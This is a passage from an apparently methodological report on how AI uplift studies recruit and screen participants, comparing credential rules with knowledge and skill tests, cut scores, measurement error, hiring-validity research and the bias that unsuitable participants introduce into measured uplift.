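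People also lose skills that remain on their records. The published limits in the Amazon study don't depend on when someone took a course, so one from 1996 counts as much as one from last spring. The minimum therefore falsely includes people who have lost the required background, and the maximum falsely excludes people, such as lapsed graduates, for skills they no longer have. Researchers could count only recent courses, but they would then overlook anyone who had kept practising since an older one.

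Screening by records can also make the opposite error, admitting people whose learning left no record. Amazon's rules for chemistry and biology mention recreational experience, which could identify hobbyists, but the nuclear rule counts only courses. As written, it would admit someone who had read reactor physics textbooks for years without enrolling in anything. Chatbots probably make this problem worse, since a person can now get months of biology tuition from them that appears on no transcript. Asking about chatbot experience, as Gupta and colleagues did, shows how familiar someone is with the tool but not what they have learned from it.

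Finally, participants may share traits because of where they were recruited, not because of the screening rule. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies in their interviews and found that most used convenience samples, recruited through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. Seven of the 16 aimed at least partly to assess the worst misuse by an attacker. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against relying heavily on such samples, and on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

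A study will mostly recruit current students if it advertises mainly through universities and, like Amazon's biology rule, requires some college science but excludes anyone with a finished degree in it. A 50-year-old electrician who took one microbiology class at night school could in theory qualify, but he is unlikely to be on a student mailing list or to know a professor who would forward the invitation. Current students are used to being taught, have recent practice in studying and often know how to get a useful answer from a chatbot, all of which could affect uplift.

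Researchers could test how much the recruitment pool matters by applying the same screening rule to a second pool, such as people contacted through an employment agency, and comparing the results. If electricians and undergraduates with one biology course gained about the same from the model, where participants came from would be less of a concern. If their gains differed, the rule would be missing something important.

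### Why researchers still use records

Screening by credentials takes little time and few resources. If reading one registration form takes five minutes, checking 2,000 of them takes about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work for one person. Giving the same 2,000 people a one-hour practical test would take 2,000 hours of their time, plus a laboratory and people to supervise it. Researchers can therefore consider many more applicants by reading forms, which matters when the eligibility rule is so narrow that most applicants don't meet it.

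Outsiders can also check the rule itself, as the comparison of Amazon's limits with Anthropic's wording shows. The *Principles and Guidelines* sets out increasing levels of openness, in which researchers first disclose what they did, then share the materials, then have an independent party verify them. A credential screen suits every level, because a company can publish the rule and an anonymous summary of participants' degrees, and an auditor can compare a sample of registrations with university records. This works only if the company reports what it collected. The Los Alamos paper gives the rule but not the participants' degrees, so readers can judge only the rule.

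A written rule is also easy to reuse. A company that tests a new model every few months can ask for one completed biology course each time, and other companies can adopt the same rule. Answering a question about her degree gives a person no advantage if she is screened again for a second study. But the people who meet the same rule may change over time. Students who take a biology course in 2026 may do half their homework with a chatbot, so their results would not be strictly comparable with those of students who took the same course five years earlier.

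Another advantage of using records in weapons research is that the screening questions contain nothing dangerous. Staff can email thousands of strangers a form about whether they have studied microbiology, store the answers on an ordinary computer and print the questions in a paper. Questions about how close someone is to being able to do harmful work would need much more care, because they could point to what matters for that work.

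## Screening by knowledge and skill tests

In a competence screen, researchers test applicants on biology before admitting them. They would probably find out within an hour that the graduate who now works in insurance has lost her laboratory skills and that the hobbyist has taught himself some. They would also have to write the test, choose a pass mark and keep applicants from cheating.

### Building the test

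Researchers first define the ability they want to measure, because knowing biology, using laboratory equipment well and following technical instructions are separate abilities. If a study sets a maximum level of expertise, such as Anthropic's 2025 "no initial specialized expertise", the test has to identify people with specialised skills so that they can be excluded. If the study sets a minimum, such as "basic technical backgrounds", it may be enough to check that applicants can follow an unfamiliar written procedure.

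Researchers can screen applicants with knowledge questions or with a work-sample test, in which the applicant performs a small piece of the real task. Knowledge questions are much cheaper. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026), a study of software security, screened programmers online with five questions that took about three minutes, and paid each applicant £0.30. At that rate, paying 2,000 applicants would cost £600. A work-sample test measures the ability more directly but needs equipment and supervisors.

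Next, researchers pilot the questions on people whose skill level they already know. They drop any question that skilled and unskilled people answer about equally well.

If the target population has some training but no expertise, the test needs easy questions to identify people who know too little and hard questions to identify people who know too much. With easy questions alone, a second-year student and a professor could both get full marks.

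### Setting the cut scores

A cut score is the lowest test score at which a study accepts an applicant. Fisdap's *How to Set a Cut Score* (2015), a testing company's guide, describes the Angoff method as by far the most common choice for certification and licensing exams. Each judge imagines a barely acceptable candidate and estimates how likely that person is to answer each question correctly. The average of the judges' estimates for a question is that question's cut score, and the average across all questions is the cut score for the test.

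Suppose a laboratory study needs people with basic training, and three judges rate five questions.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert between two units of volume | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Calculate a simple dilution | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Explain why an experiment needs a control | 65% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Recognise a contaminated culture in a photo | 50% | 40% | 45% | 45% |
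| Explain an unexpected result | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

The five averages have a mean of 58%, or 2.9 questions out of 5, so applicants need at least 3 correct answers. To set the maximum, the judges repeat the exercise while picturing someone who is only just too skilled. If their averages are now 100%, 95%, 95%, 90% and 70%, that person's expected score is 4.5 out of 5. The study would then accept people with 3 or 4 correct answers and reject anyone with 5.

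This example has too few questions for real use, because one lucky guess could move someone into or out of the study. The cut score also depends on whom the judges imagine. If they pictured a slightly better student and raised every estimate for the minimum by 10 points, the cut score would rise to 3.4 and applicants would need 4 correct answers.

ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* lists several alternatives, including the Contrasting Groups method. Judges sort real people into suitable and unsuitable groups, and researchers then look for the score that best separates the two. This method relies less on the judges' imagination, but they need some other evidence of what those people can do.

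### Errors near the cut

Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines reliability as how consistent scores are across different occasions, editions of a test or raters. Statisticians usually express it as a number between 0, for pure noise, and 1, for perfect consistency. A person's true score is the average they would get if they could take equivalent tests many times without learning from them. The standard error of measurement, or SEM, is the typical distance between a single score and the true score:

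SEM = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose 1,000 people take a 100-point test with a mean score of 50, a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 15, and a reliability of 0.84. The standard error of measurement (SEM) is then 15 × √(1 − 0.84) = 6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within 6 points of their true score.

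If the study wants novices and rejects anyone who scores 50 or more, someone with a true score of 47 belongs in the study but has a 31% chance of being rejected. The chance falls to 16% for a true score of 44 and to about 2% for a true score of 38.

If true scores also follow a bell curve, the test puts about 131 of the 1,000 people on the wrong side of the cut. Half of these errors are false inclusions and half are false exclusions. About 337 people have true scores within 6 points of the cut, and the test misplaces 107 of them, or nearly one in three, compared with fewer than one in 25 of everyone else. With a reliability of 0.64, the SEM would be 9 points and the number of errors would rise to about 205.

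A study that sets both a minimum and a maximum score misclassifies some people at each end. If this study accepted only scores from 40 to 60, it would reject about 10% of people whose true score was 50, the middle of the range.

Researchers can reduce these errors with a longer test or a second one. If all 1,000 people took two equivalent tests and researchers averaged the scores, the errors at a single cut of 50 would fall from 131 to about 95. Retesting only people near the cut would be cheaper. Researchers could also accept only novices who score below 44, which would keep out most people who are too skilled but also exclude many suitable people.

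Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, developed a method that uses scores from one version of a test to estimate how accurately the test classifies people. A study could therefore report its screening test's likely error rate without testing everyone twice.

### How researchers screen programmers

The closest developed precedent comes from software engineering, where researchers often recruit programmers through online platforms. People on these platforms describe their own skills, and some exaggerate. In *Do you really code?* (2021), Danilova and colleagues tested 16 screening questions to find ones that programmers could answer quickly and other people could not.

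*ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers* (Serafini, Otto and colleagues, 2024) describes how Danilova's team developed its screening questions. The team first tried the questions on 17 computer science students and 33 professional programmers, then gave the best ones to 52 programmers from a paid platform. Finally, it offered 47 non-programmers €2 for each correct answer and let them use any source, and many seem to have used Google.

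*Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2026), a later review of the method, reports results for two of the recommended questions, both about a short piece of code. All the programmers could name the input that one function takes, compared with 13% of non-programmers. On the second question, 94% of programmers and 7% of non-programmers correctly said what the code would output.

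An earlier study by Danilova's team shows why such questions are needed, though later papers report its results differently. The study tested 129 people whom a professional service had recruited as programmers. Serafini and colleagues report that 33 of them failed the programming test, while Ryan and colleagues report that 96 did. The figures add up to 129, so one paper has presumably swapped passes and failures. Ryan and colleagues also describe another study, in which only 55 of 260 people who said they knew a particular programming tool answered all seven questions correctly.

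In *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022), Danilova and colleagues added time limits to screener questions to make searching for answers harder. They recommended six questions with limits from 30 seconds to three minutes. In a test that gave 24 non-programmers a countdown, searching Google did not help them solve the tasks.

ChatGPT then made those time limits too long. Serafini and colleagues estimated how long a non-programmer would need to type each question into ChatGPT, wait for the reply and choose an answer. The estimated time was below the limit for all six questions, though by less than three seconds for one of them.

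The researchers responded with 28 new questions, many based on pictures. In these, a picture appears for 7 to 15 seconds before the question does, and the participant has 12 to 15 seconds to answer. They tested the questions on 51 programmers and 70 non-programmers, and asked roughly half of each group to use ChatGPT. They recommended the following six.

| What participants had to identify | Programmers without ChatGPT | Non-programmers without ChatGPT | Non-programmers with ChatGPT | Total time |
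|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler | 96.2% | 13.5% | 27.3% | 19 seconds |
| Recursion | 96.2% | 16.2% | 33.3% | 19 seconds |
| A function's name | 92.3% | 24.3% | 18.2% | 27 seconds |
| A queue | 92.3% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 19 seconds |
| A programming website | 92.3% | 18.9% | 24.2% | 19 seconds |
| A loop | 92.3% | 13.5% | 30.3% | 27 seconds |

Serafini and colleagues say that a pass mark of five out of six would admit 94.8% of programmers and exclude 99.5% of non-programmers. They calculated these rates from the average success on single questions, assuming that getting one question right makes a person no more likely to get the next one right. That assumption is doubtful because six of the 33 non-programmers with ChatGPT got more than half of the 28 questions right, which would be extremely unlikely if everyone in the group had the same low chance on every question. Either some non-programmers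 knew far more than others, or some people in the group were programmers who had lied about their skills.

None of the study's questions that required people to read code met the researchers' standard. Only 42% of programmers recognised code that tests for prime numbers. Among participants without ChatGPT, 15% of programmers and 32% of non-programmers correctly answered a question with a complicated formula. The six recommended questions mostly require people to recognise something familiar, and Serafini and colleagues acknowledge that answering them may not take programming skill. They therefore test exposure to the field more than ability in it. Similar questions about biology could help screen for a minimum level of knowledge, but they would not separate a student from an expert.

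The researchers used credentials to validate even this competence test. They needed people who were almost certainly programmers to check that programmers could pass, so they recruited freelancers with high customer ratings and at least 100 billed hours.

Genuine programmers can fail such questions too. Ryan and colleagues excluded 86 of 1,048 people from an unpaid survey for failing a coding or attention question. Three researchers then reread the excluded people's other answers and, by majority, judged 74 of them to be genuine developers. Nobody could confirm this because the survey was anonymous, but some of those excluded worked with languages unlike the one in the test. The survey was meant to cover developers of all abilities, so excluding weak ones was a mistake. In a study of people who can read unfamiliar code, excluding those who failed the coding questions might have been correct.

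### Whether chatbots can now pass

In 2025 Ryan and colleagues pasted the six questions that Danilova recommended in 2021 into five free chatbots, without any special instructions. All five answered five questions correctly, and three also answered the sixth correctly. A non-programmer who takes an untimed test at home can therefore answer most of the questions correctly by pasting them into a chatbot.

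Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* that ChatGPT can now answer screening questions built on still images. They tested video and audio questions on 74 people and found that non-programmers couldn't use ChatGPT to answer the audio ones in time. This may not last, since voice assistants can process spoken questions directly.

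*Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) describes a switch to practical questions with free-text replies, because chatbots had made ordinary screening questions too easy. But when Ryan and colleagues asked one chatbot to make a technical answer sound casual, another chatbot judged the result to be probably human. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026), a survey of open-source programmers, still screened people with questions from the 2021 set and required them to answer every one correctly.

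### Failing on purpose

The programmer studies mostly had to catch people who pretended to have a skill, but an uplift study that wants novices has to catch people who hide one. A skilled applicant can get a paid place by answering badly, and failing a test on purpose is much easier than passing one without the skill. Serafini and colleagues had a similar problem when they recruited non-programmers, and they warn that some programmers may have been included.

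Researchers can make it harder for applicants to fake their scores by advertising for people of all levels and keeping the cut scores secret. They will then have to test more unsuitable applicants, and applicants may still work out the cut scores if they compare results. Researchers can also discourage deliberate mistakes by paying for correct answers, as Serafini and colleagues did when they paid non-programmers €0.50 for each one. But a few euros won't deter someone who hopes to earn far more from a study that lasts several weeks.

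Very low scores can expose applicants who fake ignorance carelessly. On 20 questions with four options each, someone who guesses gets 5 right on average and has a 2.4% chance of getting 0 or 1. A score that low suggests that the applicant knew the answers and avoided them. The check takes almost no effort, but it will flag a few honest people and miss anyone who fakes ignorance by answering at random.

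The most thorough remedy is to remove the reward for failing the test by offering equally paid places to novices and skilled people, so that neither group gains by pretending to be the other. The researchers would have to pay for and supervise an extra group, but its results could also show whether uplift depends on skill.

### Covert AI use

An applicant who secretly uses a chatbot during the pre-test will usually score above their real ability. If the study sets a minimum score, it may admit someone who lacks the required skill. If it sets a maximum, a real novice may score above it and be excluded. The study would then tend to exclude novices who readily turn to AI, who may be the ones who gain most from a model.

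The best way to keep applicants from using chatbots is to hold the test in a supervised room without phones or computers. Applicants have to travel and staff have to be present, so researchers would probably reserve this for people who already look eligible. Time limits and audio questions are cheaper, but one set of time limits is already too generous for applicants who use ChatGPT, and later chatbots may be able to answer audio questions as well.

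Video interviews are the only technique for checking technical skill, among those Ryan and colleagues compare, that works against human fraud, chatbots and automated survey-takers alike. They consider interviews impractical for online surveys, but an uplift study is smaller and requires much more from each person. Interviewing 500 applicants for 15 minutes each would take 125 hours. Ryan and colleagues also describe a study whose researchers interviewed eight people after screening tests and had to disregard six of the interviews.

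### When the test changes the applicant

A pre-test can teach part of the task. Someone who meets an unfamiliar term in a question may look it up and arrive at the study with a useful search phrase. Because everyone takes the test before random assignment, both groups should benefit about equally and remain comparable. But the participants now know something that the target population might not, which could raise or lower the measured uplift.

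Researchers can limit a pre-test's effect on later task performance by testing a related skill instead of the task itself, giving no feedback and leaving a few weeks between the test and the study. A test of a related skill will probably predict performance less well, and some applicants will lose interest during the wait. To measure the effect, researchers could recruit pilot participants by credentials, give a random half the pre-test and compare the two halves on the task. This needs extra participants whose results may not count towards the main study.

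The questions can also reveal the purpose of the study. An applicant who guesses that it concerns weapons may drop out, or deliberately underperform later. Adding unrelated questions, such as some about cooking or electronics, would make the purpose harder to guess but would also make the test longer.

### Hazardous questions and manual skill

Many people who take a screening test never join the study, and questions that point to what matters for a harmful task would reach them too. Researchers can avoid this by testing ordinary laboratory skills with harmless materials and asking a biosecurity specialist to review every question. The score is then less directly relevant to the threat, so researchers have to argue that general skill is a reasonable substitute. If some questions must stay secret, holding the test in a supervised room also helps protect them, but the secrecy prevents outsiders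 from checking the test.

Knowledge questions also don't measure manual skill. The insurance graduate might remember what a pipette is for but use one badly, while an experienced technician might use one well but struggle to explain the theory. A study that admits only people who score below a maximum on a knowledge test could therefore exclude the graduate and admit the technician.

The remedy is a short practical test, such as having applicants transfer measured amounts of water, which staff then weigh. Weighing gives an objective score, whereas two supervisors rating technique by eye may disagree, which makes the test less reliable. A practical test takes laboratory space and staff time, and it gives applicants a little training. It also covers only one movement or procedure, so it may not show whether someone can keep an experiment going for weeks.

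### Gates after random assignment

Some studies have a gate, a test that participants must pass before going on to the main task. If the gate comes before random assignment, it works as a screen, because the model cannot yet affect who passes. If it comes after assignment, people in the model group may use the model to pass, so who passes is partly a result of the experiment.

Dropping participants who fail the screening test can bias the comparison between groups. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people to work with the internet alone or with a model's help, and each group of 100 contains 40 fast learners and 60 slow learners. All the fast learners pass the test. None of the slow learners pass with the internet alone, but 30 of the 60 pass with the model's help. On the main task, half of the fast learners and a tenth of the slow learners succeed, with or without the model.

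If the researchers analyse only people who passed, 20 of 40 succeed in the internet group (50%) and 23 of 70 in the model group (33%). The uplift appears to be −17 percentage points, although the model made nobody worse at the main task. The model helped more slow learners pass, which lowered the model group's success rate.

If everyone attempted the main task, 26 of 100 people in each group would succeed, and the study would correctly find zero uplift on that task. If safety or cost makes this impossible, researchers can keep everyone in the analysis and count those who failed the gate as unsuccessful. The success rates are then 20% and 23%, an uplift of 3 percentage points. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. It keeps the groups comparable, but the result covers the gate and the task together.

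Dropping participants who fail the test could bias the comparison even if both groups pass at the same rate. The model might help some weak participants pass and distract an equal number of strong ones so that they fail. The groups would then be the same size but would no longer contain similar people.

In the programmer research, Serafini and colleagues similarly removed seven programmers from the ChatGPT group because they had not tried to use it. Confident programmers had the least reason to use it, so the exclusion may have left a weaker group. The remaining programmers averaged 7.7 years of experience, compared with 13.2 years in the group without ChatGPT, though the groups were small and may have differed from the start.

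Researchers may still want a skill test for practical reasons, such as making sure that people can handle basic equipment. The trial by Hong and colleagues required participants to pass a pipetting test, but staff loosened the requirement on the second day because few people passed. Moving such a test before assignment protects the comparison between groups, but researchers then have to train or test people who may never enter the study.

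## How well credentials and tests predict performance

A practical test is worth its extra cost only if it predicts performance on the main task much better than a registration form does. Employers face the same choice between CVs and tests, and psychologists have been studying how well each works since the first decade of the twentieth century.

### What a validity coefficient means

Psychologists use a validity coefficient to measure how well a screen predicts performance. The coefficient is the correlation between a predictor, such as a test score or years of education, and later performance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictor is no help.

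The values in between are easier to understand as the results of sorting people by score. These figures come from a calculation that assumes scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

| Validity coefficient | Top-half scorers who also perform in the top half | Best tenth of performers who score in the top fifth | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 25% | 0.5% |
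| 0.3 | 60% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 51% | 13% |

A predictor with a correlation coefficient of 0.1 is barely better than a coin toss at identifying whether someone will perform in the top or bottom half of a group. At 0.5, it is right for two out of three people. A study of novices might reject the top fifth of scorers to exclude the most skilled tenth of applicants. Even with a coefficient of 0.5, the test would miss about half of that tenth.

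The last column shows the index of forecasting efficiency, which Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1979) describe as the oldest way to interpret the coefficient, r. The index equals 1 − √(1 − r²) and gives the percentage by which a predictor reduces the typical error in predicting one person's performance. Even good predictors score low on this index because individual performance is hard to predict. Group averages are easier to predict, and a study mostly needs the right kind of group.

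### Two reviews of hiring research

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Most of the studies it covered used supervisors' ratings to measure job performance. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the estimates of how well these methods predict performance and lowered many of them.

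| Predictor of job performance | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 0.10 | Not re-estimated |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Job-knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work-sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The figure for education comes from Hunter and Hunter's *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (1984). Sackett and colleagues had too little information to revise it.

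In both reviews, tests predict job performance better than education or experience does. The gap also seems fairly stable across workplaces. Sackett and colleagues expect the coefficient to exceed 0.23 for job-knowledge tests and 0.21 for work-sample tests in nine workplaces out of ten. The equivalent figure for years of experience is −0.07, so more experienced applicants may perform slightly worse in some workplaces.

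Schmidt and Hunter give a formula that shows what these differences mean for a group. The average performance of the people selected differs from that of all applicants by

validity coefficient × standard deviation of performance × average standardised score of those selected.

A study that wants less skilled participants might keep the lower half of applicants on some predictor. Their scores on it will average about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean for all applicants. If the predictor is a job-knowledge test with a coefficient of 0.40, their performance will average 0.32 standard deviations below that of all applicants. If it is years of education, the difference is only 0.08, and the sample is almost as skilled as one chosen at random.

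### Why the newer figures are lower

Much of the dispute concerns a statistical correction for range restriction. Suppose a company hires the half of its applicants who score highest on a test. Their scores vary only 60% as much as those of all applicants, which weakens the correlation between scores and performance. Researchers who have performance data only for employees therefore adjust the correlation upward to estimate what it would be among all applicants.

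The correction is justified when the company used the test to choose whom to hire. But in most studies, researchers test current employees whom the company hired on other grounds, such as an interview. Scores then vary almost as much among employees as among applicants, and Sackett and colleagues calculate that the right correction is usually below 10%. Earlier reviewers often took a large correction from the few studies that tested applicants and applied it to all the others.

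The range correction raised the old figure for cognitive ability from 0.36 to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues argue that such a large increase makes sense only if nearly every employer had already selected staff with a very similar test and turned most applicants away. A later set of 264 comparable studies implied a correction of about 6%.

Some psychologists object that Sackett and colleagues mostly removed the correction without replacing it, and that their method involves too many subjective decisions. When Sackett and colleagues applied the largest correction they consider plausible and assumed that supervisors' ratings were less reliable, the estimated correlation between cognitive ability and job performance rose only to 0.36.

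Range restriction doesn't explain every drop in the table. The old work-sample figure wasn't corrected for it, and fell because Sackett and colleagues used a newer review of 54 studies. For job knowledge, they also switched to a newer review, then lowered its published figure from 0.62 to 0.40 by removing a correction based on an assumed hiring rate.

The figure for experience fell because the older and newer figures measure different kinds of experience. The older one compared current employees who had been in the same job for different lengths of time. The newer one, 0.07, measures relevant experience before hiring, which is much closer to what a credential screen records.

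### Students against professionals

*Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared how well 62 computer science undergraduates and 42 professional developers from three Italian offices fixed bugs in the same version of the game Pac-Man, without help from AI. On average, the students fixed 55% of their bugs and the professionals 28%.

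The percentages exaggerate the difference, because the students had 40 minutes for four bugs and the professionals had 45 minutes for six. The students fixed about 2.2 bugs each and the professionals about 1.7. The researchers also interrupted the professionals three times with messages that imitated an impatient client or manager. The students had attended two training sessions and several earlier bug-fixing sessions, and they earned extra marks for taking part. So the study shows that modest differences in training and conditions can outweigh a professional's experience, but it is poor evidence that students are better programmers.

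Results also varied between offices. Developers at the office in central Italy did about as well as the students, while those at the other two did significantly worse. Staff at the central office had the least professional experience (an average of 2.5 years, compared with 6.7 and 10.1 at the others) but were the most likely to have a master's degree in computing (45%, compared with 7% and 25%). Education may have helped more than experience did, though three offices are too few to establish this.

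Other comparisons have mostly found small differences. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) describes a study in which 25 master's students and 17 professionals, with an average of 11 years' experience, made similar judgements about how much ten factors affect the length of a project. Romano and colleagues also describe a comparison of graduate students and professionals who were both new to a method of writing code. Apart from minor differences, neither group produced better code. Of these comparisons, this one is the most similar to an uplift study, where participants usually face an unfamiliar task.

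There is also some evidence that students can show which of two methods works better, even if they perform at a different level from professionals. According to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, students ranked alternative methods in the same order as professionals in many studies. An uplift study also compares two conditions, but ranking them correctly only shows that the model helps. A developer deciding whether a threshold has been crossed also needs to know how much it helps.

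### The password experiments

Naiakshina and colleagues gave groups with different credentials similar security tasks, in which they wrote the part of a website that stores users' passwords. A competent programmer should scramble the passwords so that anyone who steals the database can't read them. The first experiment, reported in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), involved 20 computer science students. The students who weren't explicitly told to make the storage secure all failed to do so.

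In a follow-up, *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, only 2 of 20 students attempted a secure solution without being told that security mattered, compared with 14 of 20 who were told. All 40 students had the same kind of credential, but a line in the instructions changed what most of them attempted. Many of the students who wrote insecure code evidently knew enough to attempt a secure solution.

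Students in the first experiment often said they would have stored the passwords securely if they had been working for a company. The researchers therefore hired freelance developers and let them believe the job was real. *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* reports that 17 freelancers delivered secure code and 25 did not. Like the students, the freelancers tended to ignore security unless the client asked for it, and some used outdated methods.

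*On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020) added company developers to the comparison. The company developers performed better than both the students and the freelancers, so professional status did matter when it meant a company job. But changes in the task affected them much as they had affected the students.

These experiments also point to a weakness in competence screens. A test question about password security reminds people that security matters, so it measures whether they can secure passwords when prompted, while the real task also requires them to realize on their own that they should. In an uplift study, a model may help by mentioning a step that the participant knows but would have forgotten, so someone could pass the pre-test, fail the task alone and succeed with the model.

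### From hiring to uplift studies

The hiring figures don't apply directly to an uplift study, partly because years of education is a much cruder measure than a relevant degree. Four years of history count the same as four years of microbiology. The coefficient of 0.10 therefore doesn't estimate how well a rule like Amazon's, which is based on specific courses, would predict performance.

Employers also tend to choose among applicants with similar schooling, so differences in education can explain little of the variation in their performance. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between education and cognitive ability at about 0.55 in the general population, but they assume it is zero among people who apply for the same job. Education would probably be more informative for a study that advertises to the general public than it is for employers, but probably not for a study that recruits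 undergraduates from a single university.

The tests in the hiring research also vary in how closely they match the work. A review that Sackett and colleagues use found an average uncorrected correlation of 0.22 across 164 studies of knowledge tests. Some of those tests had little to do with the job, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers. The average was 0.31 in the 59 studies whose tests matched the job. A general biology quiz may therefore be a weak screen for a study of cell culture.

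Half of the participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues came from biological science fields, so the early failures on its pipetting test hint that people can have classroom knowledge without practical laboratory skill. But the trial excluded anyone with much hands-on experience, so the failures don't show that biology students in general are bad at pipetting.

A supervisor's rating reflects months or years of work, whereas an uplift study may record a single attempt, and one contaminated dish can make a skilled person fail. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the performance measure's reliability. If a job-knowledge test has a true correlation of 0.40 with performance and one attempt at the task has a reliability of 0.36, the observed correlation would be 0.24. This noise lowers the observed correlations for both credentials and tests,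 and researchers can reduce it by giving participants several attempts.

The most important difference may be that novices in an uplift study have to learn the task as they go. Schmidt and Hunter report separate coefficients for performance in job training, which is a closer match:

- 0.56 for cognitive ability
- 0.20 for years of education
- 0.01 for years of experience

The figure for cognitive ability is probably too high, because it includes the kind of range correction that Sackett and colleagues criticise. Still, general reasoning seems to matter a good deal for learning. Education predicts training results only weakly, but twice as well as it predicts job performance.

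Schmidt and Hunter report no figures for how well job-knowledge or work-sample tests predict performance in training, because employers give these tests only to people who already know the job. Nearly all complete beginners would fail a work-sample test, so their scores would not predict who will learn fastest.

A degree may also indicate persistence. Someone who finished one has kept up with lectures, deadlines and exams for years, and an hour-long test can't measure that. In the hiring research, personality tests of conscientiousness have a coefficient of 0.30 for training performance, so such traits seem to matter. They probably matter more in an eight-week laboratory trial than in a six-hour planning exercise. A rule that excludes graduates may therefore remove some of the applicants most likely to keep going when an experiment fails.

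### Floors and ceilings need different predictors

A validity coefficient describes a predictor's accuracy across the whole range of applicants, from beginners to experts. To set an eligibility floor, researchers need a predictor that separates beginners from people with basic skills, and for a ceiling they need one that separates people with basic skills from experts. Two predictors with the same coefficient can differ in how well they work for each.

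Suppose 1,000 people apply to a biology study. Researchers know whether each has completed a college biology course and whether each can do a difficult practical task without help.

| Actual skill | Applicants | Completed the course | Can do the practical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 300 | 90 | 15 |
| Basic | 500 | 425 | 75 |
| Expert | 200 | 180 | 140 |

If we score the skill levels as 1, 2 and 3, both the course and the task have a correlation of about 0.5 with skill. Yet they do very different jobs:

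| Rule | Suitable people admitted | Unsuitable people admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Floor: must have completed the course | 605 of 700 (86%) | 90 of 300 beginners |
| Floor: must be able to do the task | 215 of 700 (31%) | 15 of 300 beginners |
| Ceiling: must not have completed the course | 285 of 800 (36%) | 20 of 200 experts |
| Ceiling: must not be able to do the task | 710 of 800 (89%) | 60 of 200 experts |

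The course works well as a floor because most people with at least basic skills have taken it. As a ceiling, it excludes nearly all the experts but also 425 of the 500 people with basic skills, who may be the people a framework describes. The practical task is a reasonable ceiling but a very poor floor, because most people with basic skills can't do it.

The software research partly fits this pattern. Romano and colleagues describe a study that found clear differences between first-year and graduate students, but comparisons of graduate students with professionals have often found little difference. Formal training seems to distinguish people better at the lower end of skill than at the upper end. An upper limit on years of experience looks like an especially weak screen, given the coefficient of 0.07 in hiring and the poor results of the most experienced Italian office.

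A credential floor still admits graduates who have forgotten the material and excludes self-taught hobbyists who know it, so an easy test of basic knowledge might work better if researchers have the resources to run one. Work-sample tests don't suit beginners, but this matters much less for a ceiling, because researchers only need to identify people who can already do the work and don't have to rank everyone who fails.

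A short time limit could let experts into a study by making them look like novices on a test meant to screen them out. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* cites studies in which experts took longer than novices because they gathered more information and considered the problem more carefully. Researchers could allow more time for difficult questions and score the quality of answers separately from speed.

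Some credentials are informative enough that researchers can exclude an applicant from a study of novices without testing her. For example, someone who has run a microbiology laboratory for ten years is very unlikely to be a novice. Researchers most need to test recent graduates, technicians and hobbyists, because their records are compatible with anything from basic competence to expertise.

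## How the wrong participants bias measured uplift

Even a good screen lets some unsuitable people into a study. They bias the result only if the model helps them more or less than it helps the target population. So a screen's error rate alone doesn't show how wrong the measured uplift is.

### The bias formula

Let *s* be a person's baseline competence, measured by their chance of succeeding at the task without the model. *D(s)* is the point uplift for people at that level, *f(s)* is the share of participants at that level, and *g(s)* is the share of the target population at that level.

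On average, a study estimates Σ *f(s)* × *D(s)*, where Σ means adding up over all levels of competence. The threshold concerns Σ *g(s)* × *D(s)*. The difference between them is the bias:

bias = Σ *D(s)* × [*f(s)* − *g(s)*]

In *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, Imai, King and Stuart (2008) derive a more general version, which they call sample selection error. They distinguish it from treatment imbalance, the differences between groups that random assignment removes on average. The formula shows that random assignment can't remove the bias, because the bias depends on who is in the study and what the model does for them, whichever group they are in.

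The bias disappears if the participants have the same mix of competence as the target population, or if *D(s)* is flat, meaning that the model helps everyone equally. Imai and colleagues describe a medical case where an unusual sample didn't bias the results. An American trial randomly assigned 237 women with breast cancer to one of two kinds of surgery. All had agreed to take part and could travel to the National Institutes of Health for follow-up. A government study later examined records of 5,000 ordinary patients and found that the results of such trials held for them too. Developers can't check their participants against real attackers in this way.

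Whether *D(s)* is flat also depends on how researchers express the effect. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a blood-pressure treatment that cut the risk of stroke by 40% in both higher-risk and lower-risk patients. In absolute terms, the risk fell by 8 percentage points in the higher-risk group but only 0.6 in the lower-risk group.

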